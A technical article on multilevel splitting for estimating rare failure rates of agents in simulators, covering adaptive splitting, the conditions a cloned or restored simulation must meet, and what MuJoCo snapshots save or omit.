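# Copying, restarting and repeating simulations for multilevel splitting

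## How splitting estimates a rare failure rate, and what it asks of a simulator

Multilevel splitting uses simulation to estimate the probability of a rare event. It copies simulated runs that have come part of the way towards the event, continues each copy separately, and corrects the final count for the copying. Researchers in nuclear physics first used it to estimate how much radiation gets through a shield, and engineers later applied it to telecommunication networks and air traffic. People who test autonomous agents, such as a driving program or a language model that operates a computer, face the same problem when the failures they care about are too rare to count. To use splitting, they must be able to return to the middle of a simulated run and continue from there more than once.

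### Counting failures directly

An episode is one run of the agent in the simulator, from a starting state to an end, and consists of a sequence of states X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on. At each step, the agent chooses an action using its policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. The simulator combines that action with random disturbances, such as a gust of wind or another driver's sudden braking, to produce the next state. The policy may also be random, as when a language model draws each word from a probability distribution. The quantity to estimate is p, the probability that an episode ends in failure. Because p depends on the simulator and the chosen distribution of disturbances as well as the agent, even an exact value would mislead if the simulator were a poor model of the world.

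The obvious approach is to run N independent episodes and take the fraction that fail. Statisticians call this crude Monte Carlo. Its relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by p, is

√((1 − p)/(Np)),

which is the square root of the relative variance that Guyader (2016), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, gives for the method. When p is small, the error is roughly one over the square root of Np, and Np is just the expected number of failures. A tester who wants a 10% error therefore needs about 100 failures. At p = 10⁻⁶ that means 100 million episodes, or a little over three years of computing at one second each. With a mere million episodes the relative error is 100%, and there is a 37% chance of seeing no failure at all.

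One remedy, importance sampling, draws disturbances from a harsher distribution than the real one, then reweights the results to compensate. It can be extremely effective, but *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) warns that a badly chosen distribution is liable to give worse results than crude Monte Carlo. Splitting keeps the original probabilities and changes only how computing time is allocated.

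### Levels, copies and the product formula

The tester first needs a level function: a number, computed during the episode, that says how close the episode has come to failure. For a driving agent it might rise as the time to collision with the nearest vehicle falls. (Other authors write "importance function" or "score function", and chemists "reaction coordinate".) The tester then picks increasing levels ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₘ, the last of which is failure itself. An episode cannot reach a level without having reached or jumped over all the lower ones, so the probability of failure factorises:

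p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ,

where p₁ is the probability that an episode reaches the first level at all, and each later pₖ is the probability that an episode reaches level k given that it has reached level k − 1. None of these factors need be small, which makes each of them cheap to estimate. L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006), in *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, set the procedure out in stages:

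1. Start N₀ episodes and run each until it reaches ℓ₁ or ends. Save the state of every episode that reaches ℓ₁, at the moment of crossing. If R₁ of them do, the estimate of p₁ is R₁/N₀.
2. Start N₁ new runs from the R₁ saved states, using most states several times over. Continue each run independently, with fresh random numbers, until it reaches ℓ₂ or ends. The estimate of p₂ is R₂/N₁.
3. Go on in the same way to ℓₘ. If no run reaches some level, the estimate of p is zero.
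4. Otherwise multiply the m fractions together.

Runs that descend from the same saved state share a past, so the fractions are not independent. Their product is still unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals p. L'Ecuyer and colleagues prove this by induction. They show that whatever happened in the earlier stages, the expected value of the next fraction, suitably averaged, is the next factor, provided that each copy continues as a genuine episode would from that state.

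Fixed splitting, in the broad sense, means that the tester chooses the levels and the number of copies before the first run. The tester can either make the same number of copies at every crossing or make as many as needed to keep the total number of runs in each stage constant. L'Ecuyer and colleagues use "fixed splitting" only for the first method and call the second "fixed effort".

If the tester makes a fixed number of copies at each crossing, that number must be chosen carefully. If a run reaches the next level with probability q and the tester makes c copies, each crossing leads on average to cq crossings of the next level. The number of runs grows exponentially from level to level if cq is above 1, and the runs die out well before failure if it is below 1. Glasserman and colleagues show that about 1/q copies is best as the event becomes rarer. In one of their queueing experiments, each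 setting had about 500 seconds of computing time. The simulation completed 490,000 starting runs and all their descendants with five copies per crossing, which is close to the best number, but only 1,150 with eight copies.

Holding the total number of copies constant prevents the explosion, and L'Ecuyer and colleagues usually prefer this method because q isn't known beforehand. It takes more memory, because the tester must store every crossing state until the stage ends. If each crossing instead produces a set number of copies, the tester can follow one copy to its end before starting the next, and needs to store only one state per level.

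### One in a million in six stages

Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ and the tester has found five intermediate levels that, with failure as the sixth, make every factor 0.1. Each stage has 1,000 runs. In a typical stage, about 100 runs reach the next level, and the tester copies each of those about ten times to get back to 1,000. If the six counts were 104, 96, 110, 91, 99 and 102, the estimate would be 0.104 × 0.096 × 0.110 × 0.091 × 0.099 × 0.102, or about 1.01 × 10⁻⁶.

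A fraction based on n independent runs with success probability q has relative variance (1 − q)/(qn), here 0.9/100 = 0.009. If the six stages were independent, the relative variance of the splitting estimate would be roughly the sum of theirs, 6 × 0.009 = 0.054, which gives a relative error of about 23%. (The exact relative variance, including cross terms, is 0.055.) Crude Monte Carlo reaches a relative variance of 0.054 when Np = 1/0.054, so it needs about 18.5 million episodes, compared with 6,000 runs for splitting.

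The ratio of roughly 3,000 only approximates the saving in computing time. Runs in the later stages are shorter because they start in mid-episode, but most of them fall back from danger, and the tester has to follow them until they end. L'Ecuyer and colleagues count this as an important part of the work. Saving and restoring states also takes time. In the same idealised analysis, the optimal number of stages is −ln(p)/2, about seven here, with a probability near 0.135 of passing each. Six stages with a probability of 0.1 each are close to that.

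The independence assumption is much the weaker part of the calculation. Two episodes can cross the same level in very different states: one car is two metres from another because both are parking, and a second car is two metres from another at motorway speed. If the chance of going on to the next level depends on the entry state, ten copies of one state carry less information than ten separate arrivals. Garvels, van Ommeren and Kroese, in *On the importance function in splitting simulation*, work this out for two stages. With c copies of each entry state and n second-stage runs in all, the variance of the second fraction is

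(q(1 − q) + (c − 1)V)/n,

where V is the variance of the success probability across entry states. In the worst case for the example, a tenth of the entry states would lead on with certainty and the rest never. V is then 0.09, the variance of that stage is ten times as large, and the 1,000 runs are worth exactly the 100 states they came from.

The formula also implies that, under a good level function, every state on a level should have the same chance of reaching the next one. A level function that increases with the true probability of eventual failure would satisfy this condition, but finding that function is as hard as the original problem.

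A poor level function does not bias the estimate, which makes the damage hard to notice. In *A Large Deviations Perspective on the Efficiency of Multilevel Splitting*, Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998) consider a process that usually reaches an intermediate level by a different route from the one it usually takes to the rare event. Splitting then multiplies runs that are on the wrong route. Under their conditions, the estimate is too low with high probability, even over a large number of runs, and a rare, very large overestimate restores the average. They call this "apparent bias". In testing an agent's safety, underestimating the failure rate is worse than overestimating it, and the 23% in the example does not reveal this error.

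### Setting the levels during the run

Fixed splitting requires the tester to choose sensible levels before knowing how the agent fails. Adaptive multilevel splitting (AMS) sets the levels during the procedure instead. In the version from *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation* (Cérou and Guyader, 2007), the tester runs n episodes to the end and records the highest level that each reached. The tester keeps the best k runs, takes the highest value among the other n − k as the new level, and replaces those n − k with new runs that start from it. Each round multiplies the estimate by k/n, and a final factor accounts for the share of runs that have reached the target when the procedure stops.

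Cérou and Guyader prove that, for a one-dimensional process and large n, adaptive splitting has the same variance as fixed splitting with perfectly spaced levels, though it requires some sorting. They tested it on a random motion with drift whose true probability of reaching a barrier was about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 20,000 runs, the error was about 5%.

*On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Delyon and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version that replaces one run at a time. The method starts with N finished runs and discards the one with the lowest maximum. It then picks one of the survivors at random, copies it up to the moment when it first passed the discarded run's maximum, and simulates a new continuation from there. These steps repeat until all N runs have reached failure. If that takes J replacements, the estimate is (1 − 1/N)ᴶ.

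With 1,000 runs and p = 10⁻⁶, J is about 13,800. In the best case the relative variance is −ln(p)/N, or 0.0138, which gives a relative error of about 12%. That is half the error of the six-stage example, with about two and a half times as many runs. Cérou and colleagues also derive the term that raises the variance above this minimum, and it again measures how much the chance of failure varies among states on the same level. With AMS, the tester no longer has to place the levels but still has to find the level function.

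L'Ecuyer and colleagues described the estimator of the first adaptive method as biased, but *Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2015) proves that AMS with exact resampling is unbiased no matter how many runs it discards at a time.

AMS requires more of the simulator than fixed splitting in one respect. The tester learns where to copy a run only after that run has finished, because the copying point depends on the maximum of another run. Unless there is another way to return to an earlier state, the tester has to save a state each time a run reaches a new maximum, rather than only at a few preset levels.

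### From particle physics to adaptive levels

Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published the idea in 1951, for particles passing through matter. When a particle entered a more important region, they replaced it with two, each with half the weight, and followed the two separately. Others applied the idea to queues in the 1970s. In 1991 Manuel and José Villén-Altamirano, who worked on telecommunication traffic, introduced RESTART, a variant that keeps one copy at each crossing as the original and stops the other copies when they fall back below the level where they began. In 1999 Glasserman and colleagues provided the branching-process analysis behind the rule of 1/q copies, and in 2007 Cérou and Guyader removed the need to fix the levels in advance.

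RESTART also has the clearest software requirements of the variants. Kelling (1996), in *A Framework for Rare Event Simulation of Stochastic Petri Nets Using "RESTART"*, built it into a general modelling tool. The program saves the model's state at a threshold, then later restores that state and simulates the interval again "using a different stream of random numbers".

### Four degrees of access

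The state here has to be the full state, meaning everything in the simulator and agent at a given moment that affects the distribution of what happens next. A snapshot is a stored copy of that state, from which a simulation can restart. A clone is a simulation that continues from another simulation's snapshot.

Most simulators take their randomness from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. This sequence is called the random stream, and the simulation's position in it is how many of the numbers it has used. If a snapshot includes the generator, two clones that restart from it at the same position will have identical futures, so the second clone adds no information. This is why Kelling uses a different stream.

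A deterministic simulator gives the same trajectory whenever it has the same initial state, inputs and seeds. This repeatability allows a tester who cannot save the simulator's state to return to a point mid-episode by replay, which means running the simulator again from the start with the recorded inputs or seeds. A black-box simulator is one that the tester can run but whose internal state the tester can neither read nor set. Only some black-box simulators allow replay.

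What a tester can do with splitting depends on which of these handles the software offers. There are four cases, from the most access to the least:

1. *Save and restore.* The tester can store the full state in mid-episode and start clones from it. Splitting works as described, for the price of a save at each crossing and a restore for each clone.
2. *Replay.* The tester cannot store the state but can repeat the inputs or seeds of a deterministic simulator. To make a clone, the tester reruns the episode up to the crossing and switches to new random numbers there. The algorithm is unchanged, but every clone costs the whole stretch from the start to the crossing.
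3. *Episode parameters only.* The tester chooses conditions before the episode starts, such as the weather or the position of other vehicles, and has no hold on it afterwards. Copying in mid-episode is out, though a form of splitting over the parameters themselves remains possible.
4. *Run only.* The tester can start episodes and observe them, and nothing else.

Save-and-restore and replay also both require the tester to be able to compute the level function while the episode is running. If the simulator reports only pass or fail at the end, the tester cannot identify a level crossing at which to copy the run. The full state includes the agent as well as its surroundings, so saving every variable of a simulated road is not enough if the tester cannot also return the driver to the same moment.

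## What the mathematics requires of a copied simulation

Given the saved state, a clone's future must have the same probability distribution as its parent's future would have had without the interruption. The clone need not repeat what its parent did after the crossing, and one that did would be useless.

### The condition on a clone

Let T be the step at which an episode first crosses a level, and S the full state at that step. Take any event A that concerns only what comes after T, such as reaching the next level before the episode ends. The condition is

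P(A in the clone, given the episode up to T) = P(A in an uninterrupted episode, given that it is in state S).

The right-hand side contains S but none of the earlier history. A process is Markov if its future depends on its past only through its present state. The full state has this property by definition, but the variables that a tester saves may not.

Glasserman and colleagues consider a queue in which several jobs can arrive in the same step, so the queue can overshoot a level. If the levels are at 10, 20 and 30 jobs, the queue may cross the second level at 20 jobs or at 23, and its chance of reaching 30 differs between the two cases. A snapshot that recorded only "second level" would lose the exact number of jobs.

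The definition of failure can also add variables to the state. Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018), in *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities*, estimate the probability that the average of some quantity over a whole run exceeds a threshold. The current position of the process doesn't determine that average, so they add the running average to the state, which makes the process Markov again. Similarly, if a driving agent fails by tailgating for more than 30 seconds in total, the snapshot must include how long it has tailgated so far.

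Because T is random, the Markov property has to hold at a random time. Under the strong Markov property, it does so if T is a stopping time, meaning a time that an observer can recognise when it arrives, without looking ahead. *Genetic Genealogical Models in Rare Event Analysis* (Cérou, Del Moral and colleagues, 2006) assumes the strong Markov property for splitting in continuous time. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) points out that it always holds for simulators that advance in discrete steps.

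"The first step with a gap under two metres" is a stopping time, but "the step with the smallest gap of the whole episode" isn't, because the parent by definition never came closer afterwards, whereas a clone can. AMS works with finished runs, so it could easily branch at a step that isn't a stopping time. It avoids this by copying the parent up to its first step above the discarded run's maximum, which doesn't depend on where the parent's own maximum lies.

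The left-hand side of the condition depends on where the clone gets its randomness. Bréhier and colleagues define the new part of a run as a function of the past and a random variable U that is independent of everything the algorithm has drawn before. In software, U is the sequence of random numbers the clone uses after the restore. These numbers must be new and come from the distribution that the original would have used. A tester who gave the clones stronger gusts of wind to provoke more failures would be doing importance sampling and would have to reweight the results.

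A tester can save less than the full state if the missing part can be redrawn from its conditional distribution given everything that has happened. Bréhier and colleagues describe a variant of AMS that does this on a small scale. It returns to the step before the crossing and redraws the next step until the run crosses again. Accepting the first redraw whether or not it crossed would be wrong, because the parent did cross. For a hidden variable such as road friction, the tester rarely knows the conditional distribution, so saving the variable is much easier.

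### Why correlated clones do not bias fixed splitting

Suppose the tester starts N₀ episodes and makes c copies at every crossing, with m levels including failure. Call a path from start to end, through one particular copy at each level, a lineage. There are N₀cᵐ⁻¹ possible lineages, if one counts those that would have descended from runs that ended early. The estimate is the share that fail:

p̂ = (number of lineages that end in failure) / (N₀cᵐ⁻¹).

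The numerator is a sum with one term per lineage, equal to 1 if the lineage passes every stage and 0 if it doesn't. When the clones satisfy the condition, each lineage taken on its own is a genuine episode, so each term has expectation p. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, however strongly the terms depend on one another, so the average of p̂ is p.

The dependence shows up in the variance. If n clones each succeed with probability q and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the fraction that succeed is

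(q(1 − q)/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 1,000 independent clones with q = 0.1, the relative error is 9.5%. A correlation of 0.01 between clones raises it to 31%. Some correlation comes from the shared starting state, and more can arise if, for example, all the clones run on one overloaded machine. Cérou and Guyader remark that if a tester makes more than 1/q copies per crossing, most of the computing time goes to highly correlated runs.

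The argument still holds if siblings depend on each other, but a clone's new random numbers must be independent of its own past. Otherwise, the lineage would no longer be a genuine episode. If the tester holds the total number of runs constant, the number of copies each state receives depends on how many other runs crossed, so the new numbers must also be independent of the other runs' earlier stages.

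### What the theorem on adaptive splitting assumes

In AMS the next level depends on the results of all the runs, so the sum can no longer be separated by lineage. Bréhier and colleagues use a different method to prove that the estimate is unbiased. Their theorem holds for any level function, any number of runs n and any minimum number k of runs to discard per round. Earlier proofs assumed that the level function was the true probability of failure and that new runs came from the exact distribution of runs above the current level.

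The proof gives every run a weight, initially 1/n, and follows the expected value of the weighted share of failures, given what each run has done up to the current level. Each round has three steps, and none of them changes this expected value on average:

1. *Branching.* Suppose K of the n runs never exceed the current level. The algorithm retires them and copies survivors until there are n active runs again. Each survivor then accounts for n/(n − K) runs on average, itself included, and the algorithm multiplies its weight by (n − K)/n to compensate.
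2. *Resampling.* Each clone keeps its parent's path up to the crossing and receives a new ending. Given the path so far, the new ending has the same distribution as the parent's. This is where the proof relies on a correct restore.
3. *Choosing the next level.* The algorithm now takes into account what the runs did between the old level and the new one. New information can move an expected value up or down, but on average it leaves it where it was.

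A quantity with this property is a martingale, so by a theorem of Doob's, the algorithm can stop after a random number of rounds without changing the quantity's mean. That mean starts at p, so the final estimate also has mean p.

The theorem also requires the algorithm to use only what the runs have done up to the current level when it retires runs, allots copies or stops. A tester may favour runs that reached that level by a little-explored route, if the tester adjusts their weights accordingly, but may not favour runs already known to fail later. The algorithm must also finish after finitely many rounds with probability one. To keep only the n active runs in memory, the tester needs a level function that exceeds some fixed value whenever the agent fails.

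The proof also requires the runs' endings to be independent, given their paths up to the current level. If two runs shared their noise, seeing one fall back would change the distribution of the other's unseen ending from the one the resampling step requires. The theorem therefore doesn't cover correlated clones, although fixed splitting allows them.

Because AMS estimates are unbiased, Bréhier and Lelièvre recommend running AMS many times in parallel and averaging the results. They also recommend comparing estimates from different level functions, which should agree within their sampling errors. Persistent disagreement could be due to a faulty restore, but highly variable estimates can also cause it. In one experiment by Bréhier and colleagues, with two possible routes to the rare event, the estimates varied so much that the confidence intervals for three level functions still did not overlap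 after six million repetitions at the lowest noise setting, even though the copying was correct.

### Runs with the same maximum

Cérou and Guyader assumed in 2007 that the runs' maxima have a continuous distribution, so that two runs never have exactly the same maximum. In discrete time, ties can occur even with a continuous level function. If the first step that takes a parent above the current level is also the highest point of its run, a clone that starts from that step and only falls back will have the same maximum. If the level function takes whole-number values, such as the number of safeguards an agent has disabled, most runs will be tied.

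The theorem requires the algorithm to retire every run whose maximum is at or below the current level, even if there are more than k of them, and to multiply the estimate by (n − K)/n, where K is the number retired. The algorithm must choose parents only from runs that went strictly above the level, and copy each parent up to and including its first step strictly above the level. If all n runs are tied short of failure, there is nothing left to copy and the estimate is zero. These zeros must be included in the average, because a tester who discards them and reruns the algorithm will overestimate p.

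Bréhier and colleagues measured the effect of handling ties wrongly. They simulated a random motion with drift in steps of 0.1, starting at 1, and estimated the probability that it passes 1.9 before it falls below 0.1. The table gives averages over six million repetitions with 100 runs each, at two noise levels.

| Treatment of ties | Higher noise | Lower noise |
|---|---|---|
| As the theorem prescribes | 3.60 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
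| Exactly one run retired per round | 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| The same, and clones may start exactly at the current level | 3.26 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The worst estimate is about 86 times too low. These errors disappear as the time step shrinks, because ties become rarer, but a smaller time step does not help when the level function counts safeguards.

*Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (Walter, 2015) studies ties in an idealised setting, where the tester can draw new runs directly from the distribution above a given level. When runs tie, the usual estimator does not converge to p as the number of runs grows. Walter corrects for r tied runs out of N with the factor 1 − r/N, which is the same factor as in the theorem. When the level function takes only whole-number values, AMS that handles ties correctly is in effect fixed splitting with a level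 at every whole number.

### Clones that repeat the parent's random numbers

The condition is easiest to violate when the snapshot is complete. If the tester restores everything, including the state of the random generator, each clone does exactly what its parent would have done.

If every copy has the same outcome as its original, fixed splitting reduces to crude Monte Carlo. With equal numbers of copies per state, the estimate is the fraction of the initial episodes that fail. The copies add no information, but the estimate remains unbiased because each lineage is a genuine episode.

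In the earlier example with six stages of 1,000 runs and p = 10⁻⁶, the fault would not show in the first three stages. About 100 of the initial runs cross the first level. On average, ten of those would have gone on to the second level, and with ten copies each they produce 100 crossings out of 1,000, as expected. About one of these ten would have gone on to the third level, and its 100 copies again give the expected count. The fourth stage then consists of 1,000 identical copies of one state, so either all of them cross or none do. The final estimate is zero with probability 99.9%. Otherwise it is at least 1/1,000, a thousand times too high.

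In AMS, a clone of this kind has the same maximum as its parent, so no run gets past the best initial run. Copies of that run replace the others until all the runs are tied, and the estimate is zero unless that run had already failed. A program that always removed exactly one run and allowed clones to start at the current level would keep replacing identical runs forever.

### One seed for every restore

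A tester who notices this problem may reset the random number generator after each restore, but always to the same seed. Clones of the same state then repeat each other instead of their parent, so ten of them provide no more information than one. Clones of different states differ, but they all encounter the same gusts of wind in the same order.

By the variance formula, the variance of a stage approaches ρq(1 − q) rather than zero as n grows, where ρ is now the average correlation between clones. With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the relative error of the stage is 95% for both 1,000 and 10,000 clones. With independent clones, it would fall from 9.5% to 3%. In the extreme case, where every run crosses the level in the same state, the clones all succeed or all fail, so the estimated factor is 0 or 1.

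If the seed is written into the program, repeating the whole procedure doesn't remove its effect. New initial episodes give slightly different answers, but these cluster around a value that depends on that one seed, so their small spread makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

With several levels, reusing a seed also biases the estimate. Suppose a run passes the second level if the first random number after the restore is below 0.1, and likewise the third. The probability of passing both should be 0.01. If every restore uses the same seed, a run that passes the second level draws the same number again after the next restore and passes the third, so the probability is 0.1. The estimate is ten times too high on average, even if the tester draws a new seed for each repetition of the procedure, because the clone's random numbers are no longer independent of its past. To avoid this,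 every clone needs a seed, or a section of the random stream, that no other run has used.

### A hidden variable redrawn on restore

Suppose a simulated road is icy in 1% of episodes. The car crosses the level, say by sliding towards another vehicle, with probability 0.5 on ice and 0.01 on a dry road. After a crossing, it crashes with probability 0.2 on ice and 0.001 on a dry road.

| Road | Share of episodes | Chance of crossing | Share of crossings | Chance of a crash after crossing |
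|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.2 |
| Dry | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.001 |

The true probability of a crash is

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00101.

Suppose that the snapshot contains every vehicle's position and speed but not the condition of the road, and that the simulator draws a new road condition on each restore. Only 1% of the clones are then on ice, compared with 34% of the episodes that crossed. The first factor is still correct, at 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0149. The second becomes 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00299, when it should be 0.0678. Their product is 0.0000446, about 23 times too low.

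Running more clones makes the tester more confident in the wrong number without correcting it. The fault is also worst where splitting is supposed to help most, because a dangerous hidden condition is probably more common among the runs that cross a level than among all runs.

The faulty procedure can also overestimate the probability. If the two crossing probabilities were swapped, as might happen if a cautious agent kept much larger gaps on ice, the true probability would be 0.000515, but the faulty procedure would give 0.00148, nearly three times the true value.

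Crashes are frequent enough here that crude Monte Carlo would expose the mistake. Running 100,000 uninterrupted episodes with the original road would produce about 101 crashes, whereas the faulty estimate implies between four and five. If the target event is far rarer, a tester can make the same check on a milder, more frequent event, using the same snapshots.

### Restores that are nearly exact

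A restore may also get the distribution slightly wrong. Let e be the largest difference between the probabilities that restored and uninterrupted runs give to any event after the crossing, whatever the saved state. (Statisticians call this the total variation distance.)

Reaching failure from the last level at which the tester makes copies is one such event, so a restore error of at most e changes its probability by at most e from every saved state, and therefore by at most e on average. If the true probability of this last stage is q and everything before it is exact, the relative error in p is at most e/q. With q = 0.1 and e = 0.01, that is at most 10%. The estimate is therefore less sensitive to errors in the final restore when failure is more likely from the last level.

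When several stages are inexact, the errors can multiply. If each of five restored stages is 10% too high, the estimate is 1.61 times the true value (1.1⁵), or 0.59 times (0.9⁵) if each is 10% too low.

Errors at early levels also change which states reach the later ones. In the six-stage example, the probability of failure from the first level is 10⁻⁵. Suppose that one restore in a thousand (e = 0.001) corrupts the scene and leaves the car overlapping another vehicle, so that it crashes at once. The probability of failure from the first level then rises to about 10⁻³, and the estimate of p is about 100 times too high. The 10% rule for single stages does not prevent this, because the corrupted runs pass every later level with certainty.

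To bound the total error, one can replace the inexact restores by exact ones, one level at a time. The replacement at a given level can change the estimate's mean by at most e times the probability of getting that far. The total error is therefore at most

e × (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₘ₋₁),

where Pₖ is the probability that a run reaches level k when the restores are inexact. In the example the sum is about 0.11, so the error can be as large as 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, or 110 times p. This is a worst case. If the restore disturbs only details that have little to do with danger, the actual error may be negligible, but e alone won't tell the tester which situation applies.

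### When the simulator has to be deterministic

The condition compares distributions, so a simulator that never produces the same trajectory twice can satisfy it. For example, variable timing between processors may make two restores of one snapshot diverge even with identical seeds. If this uncontrolled noise has the same distribution in restored and uninterrupted runs, given the saved state, it is part of the randomness over which p is defined. Each clone then gets its own draw of the noise without any action by the tester.

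Noise that is correlated over time is more troublesome. Suppose an agent depends on a remote server whose response time drifts over several hours, and slow responses make both crossings and failures more likely. If the tester restores a clone the next morning, the server may be fast again. Like the ice on the road, the server's load is part of the full state but missing from the snapshot. The restore itself can also make the clone's task harder than the original's, if the agent runs slowly for the first few steps while its program loads data back into memory and the simulated traffic keeps moving.

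Some deterministic simulators draw all their randomness, such as the weather and the positions of the other cars, before the first step. If the agent is also deterministic, nothing random remains after the crossing, so giving the clones new seeds will not make them differ. Such a system needs methods that vary the starting conditions. Testers who return to a crossing by replay need determinism, because the episode has to reach the same state again.

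With a noisy simulator, the tester has to verify a restore statistically, because comparing two trajectories step by step doesn't work. The tester runs many episodes up to the crossing, lets half of them continue undisturbed, saves and restores the other half once, and compares the fractions that reach the next level. On the icy road, where the fractions would be 6.8% and 0.3%, a few hundred crossings per group would reveal the fault. Detecting a difference of one percentage point around q = 0.1 at three standard errors takes about 16,000 crossings per group.

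## What a snapshot must contain, and what simulators let a tester save

Most simulators for testing control policies can save their state, and their manuals usually describe what is saved. These descriptions are fairly good evidence of what a snapshot lacks, because a variable missing from a detailed list is probably missing from the snapshot too. They are weaker evidence that a restored run will continue correctly, because they describe what the developers meant to save, and it takes an experiment to find out whether the developers forgot something. Manuals also cover only the simulator, whereas the full state includes the agent and the scripts that connect it to the simulator.

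### The full state, item by item

Suppose a simulated robot arm is carrying a can to a basket. Failure means dropping the can, and the tester wants to copy the episode at the moment the can begins to slip.

The snapshot needs the position and velocity of every body and joint. Gymnasium, a library of standard test environments, describes the state of its robots in the physics engine MuJoCo with only these two quantities. But the snapshot also needs any values the simulator drew at random at the start of the episode, such as the weight of the can and the friction of its surface. Simulators often store these values with the scene description rather than with the positions and velocities, so a snapshot can omit them, as it did the ice on the road.

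While bodies touch, the engine computes the contact forces at every step, usually with an iterative solver that starts from a guess and improves it. The guess is often the previous step's solution, called the warm start. Some engines also keep a contact cache, a record of where bodies touch and how hard they press. According to the *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's manual, the engine's contact problem has a single solution, so the warm start has no perceptible effect if the solver runs until it converges. The effect becomes significant if the tester caps the number of iterations to save time.

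Even a difference in the last decimal place soon leads to a different trajectory, because contact amplifies it. MuJoCo's documentation attributes this to rigid-body physics in general, not to the simulator's design. Splitting still works if these differences don't change the distribution of outcomes. Saving the warm start is still worthwhile, because the tester can then check a restore by confirming that it reproduces the trajectory exactly.

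Actuators and controllers have internal state too. A simulated muscle takes time to build up force, and many motor controllers add up past errors to correct a persistent one. In the example, that running sum may hold the arm up against the weight of the can. If a restore sets it to zero, the arm sags for a few steps, just when the can is slipping. Scoring scripts can also depend on such values. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, examined five robot benchmarks and found that the success checks in one of them read the commanded gripper opening, which the physics state doesn't include.

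A snapshot must also include signals in transit. If commands take 200 milliseconds to reach the motors and the controller sends one every 10 milliseconds, 20 commands are in transit at once. A clone without them lacks corrections that the controller had already sent in the parent run. Stepanov and Novikov (2026), in *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime*, describe the same problem in software that analyses data as they arrive. If a program has read one half of a pair and is waiting for the other, the first half exists only in a buffer. Scheduled events must be saved too, such as a pedestrian in a driving simulator who is due to step into the road in three seconds.

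An episode usually has several clocks, including the simulator's own time and a counter that enforces the time limit. If the limit is 1,000 steps and a run crosses a level at step 900, each of its clones should have 100 steps left in which to fail. If restoring the snapshot resets the counter, each clone gets 1,000 steps and the estimated failure probability will be too high. Clocks can also matter in less obvious places. MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) records that in version 3.8.1 one of the engine's solvers processed the contact constraints in a pseudo-random order seeded with the simulation time. A clone with the wrong time would have solved the same contacts in a different order. The developers switched to a fixed seed 16 days later.

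The simulator, the environment's script and the library that samples the policy's actions may each have their own random generator. As Stepanov and Novikov point out, the original seed is not enough to continue a run from the middle without repeating the whole history, so the program must save each generator's current state. For splitting, the tester needs these saved states only to check the restore, because the clones should get new random streams. The snapshot must still include the current value of any ongoing noise. For example, if a gust of wind builds up and dies down over several seconds, the snapshot must keep its present strength, and only its later changes should come from the new stream.

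A snapshot must include the memory that a recurrent policy carries from one step to the next, or the frame stack of a policy that receives the last few camera images together. Scripts often fill this stack with copies of a single image at the start of an episode. If they do the same after a restore, everything in view appears to stand still, and the agent has to act on that false picture in a dangerous situation. If a policy chooses several actions at once, the snapshot must also include the actions not yet taken. It needs the network's weights only if the agent keeps learning during the episode.

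### MuJoCo's state functions

MuJoCo keeps the description of the robot and scene in one data structure, `mjModel`, and everything that changes over time in another, `mjData`. The tester copies parts of `mjData` out with `mj_getState` and writes them back with `mj_setState`, using a flag to choose the parts. MuJoCo defines these combinations:

| Flag | Contents |
|---|---|
| `mjSTATE_PHYSICS` | Positions, velocities, actuator activations, history of delayed signals |
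| `mjSTATE_FULLPHYSICS` | The physics state, the time, and the state of any plugins |
| `mjSTATE_USER` | Control signals, applied forces, bodies moved from outside, constraints switched on or off, a block of user data |
| `mjSTATE_INTEGRATION` | All of the above and the warm start |

The integration state contains every input to the calculation of the next step, so two copies with the same integration state and the same model should produce identical output. For a walking robot with 20 bodies, 25 degrees of freedom and 19 motors, the integration state is about 240 numbers, or 2 kilobytes, and half of that is a table of external forces that most simulations never use. A thousand crossing states would take about 2 megabytes. A frame stack of four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels takes 28 kilobytes, so the policy's data can take up more of a snapshot than the physics state.

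The fields a snapshot must save can change when the engine is updated. MuJoCo (2026) added delayed signals and the history buffer in version 3.5.0 in February. An older script that saves positions, velocities and activations by name would still run on a model with delays, but it would lose the commands in transit. A script that uses the combined flag saves the new field automatically.

The integration state can still omit four things. The first is any change to `mjModel`. Testers often vary masses and friction between episodes by altering the model directly, and no state flag covers those values. If a clone runs in a process where another episode has set a different friction, it continues with the wrong friction. The tester must save the altered values separately or copy the whole model.

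Snapshots can also fail to record which objects are asleep. To save time, MuJoCo can stop simulating objects that have come to rest, an option its *Changelog* (2025) lists as a preliminary release in December. The usual state functions wake these objects on restore, and only a copy of the entire `mjData` keeps them asleep. Waking them often makes little difference, but a tester can also place an object in mid-air, asleep from the start, where it stays until something touches it. After an ordinary restore that object would fall, although it never fell in the parent simulation.

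A controller may also keep its memory in the tester's own program, and MuJoCo saves that memory only if the tester has put it in the block of user data. The same is true of the state of random number generators. The engine is deterministic, so gusts, sensor noise and the policy's sampling all come from code outside it, and the tester can give each clone new random numbers without changing the physics.

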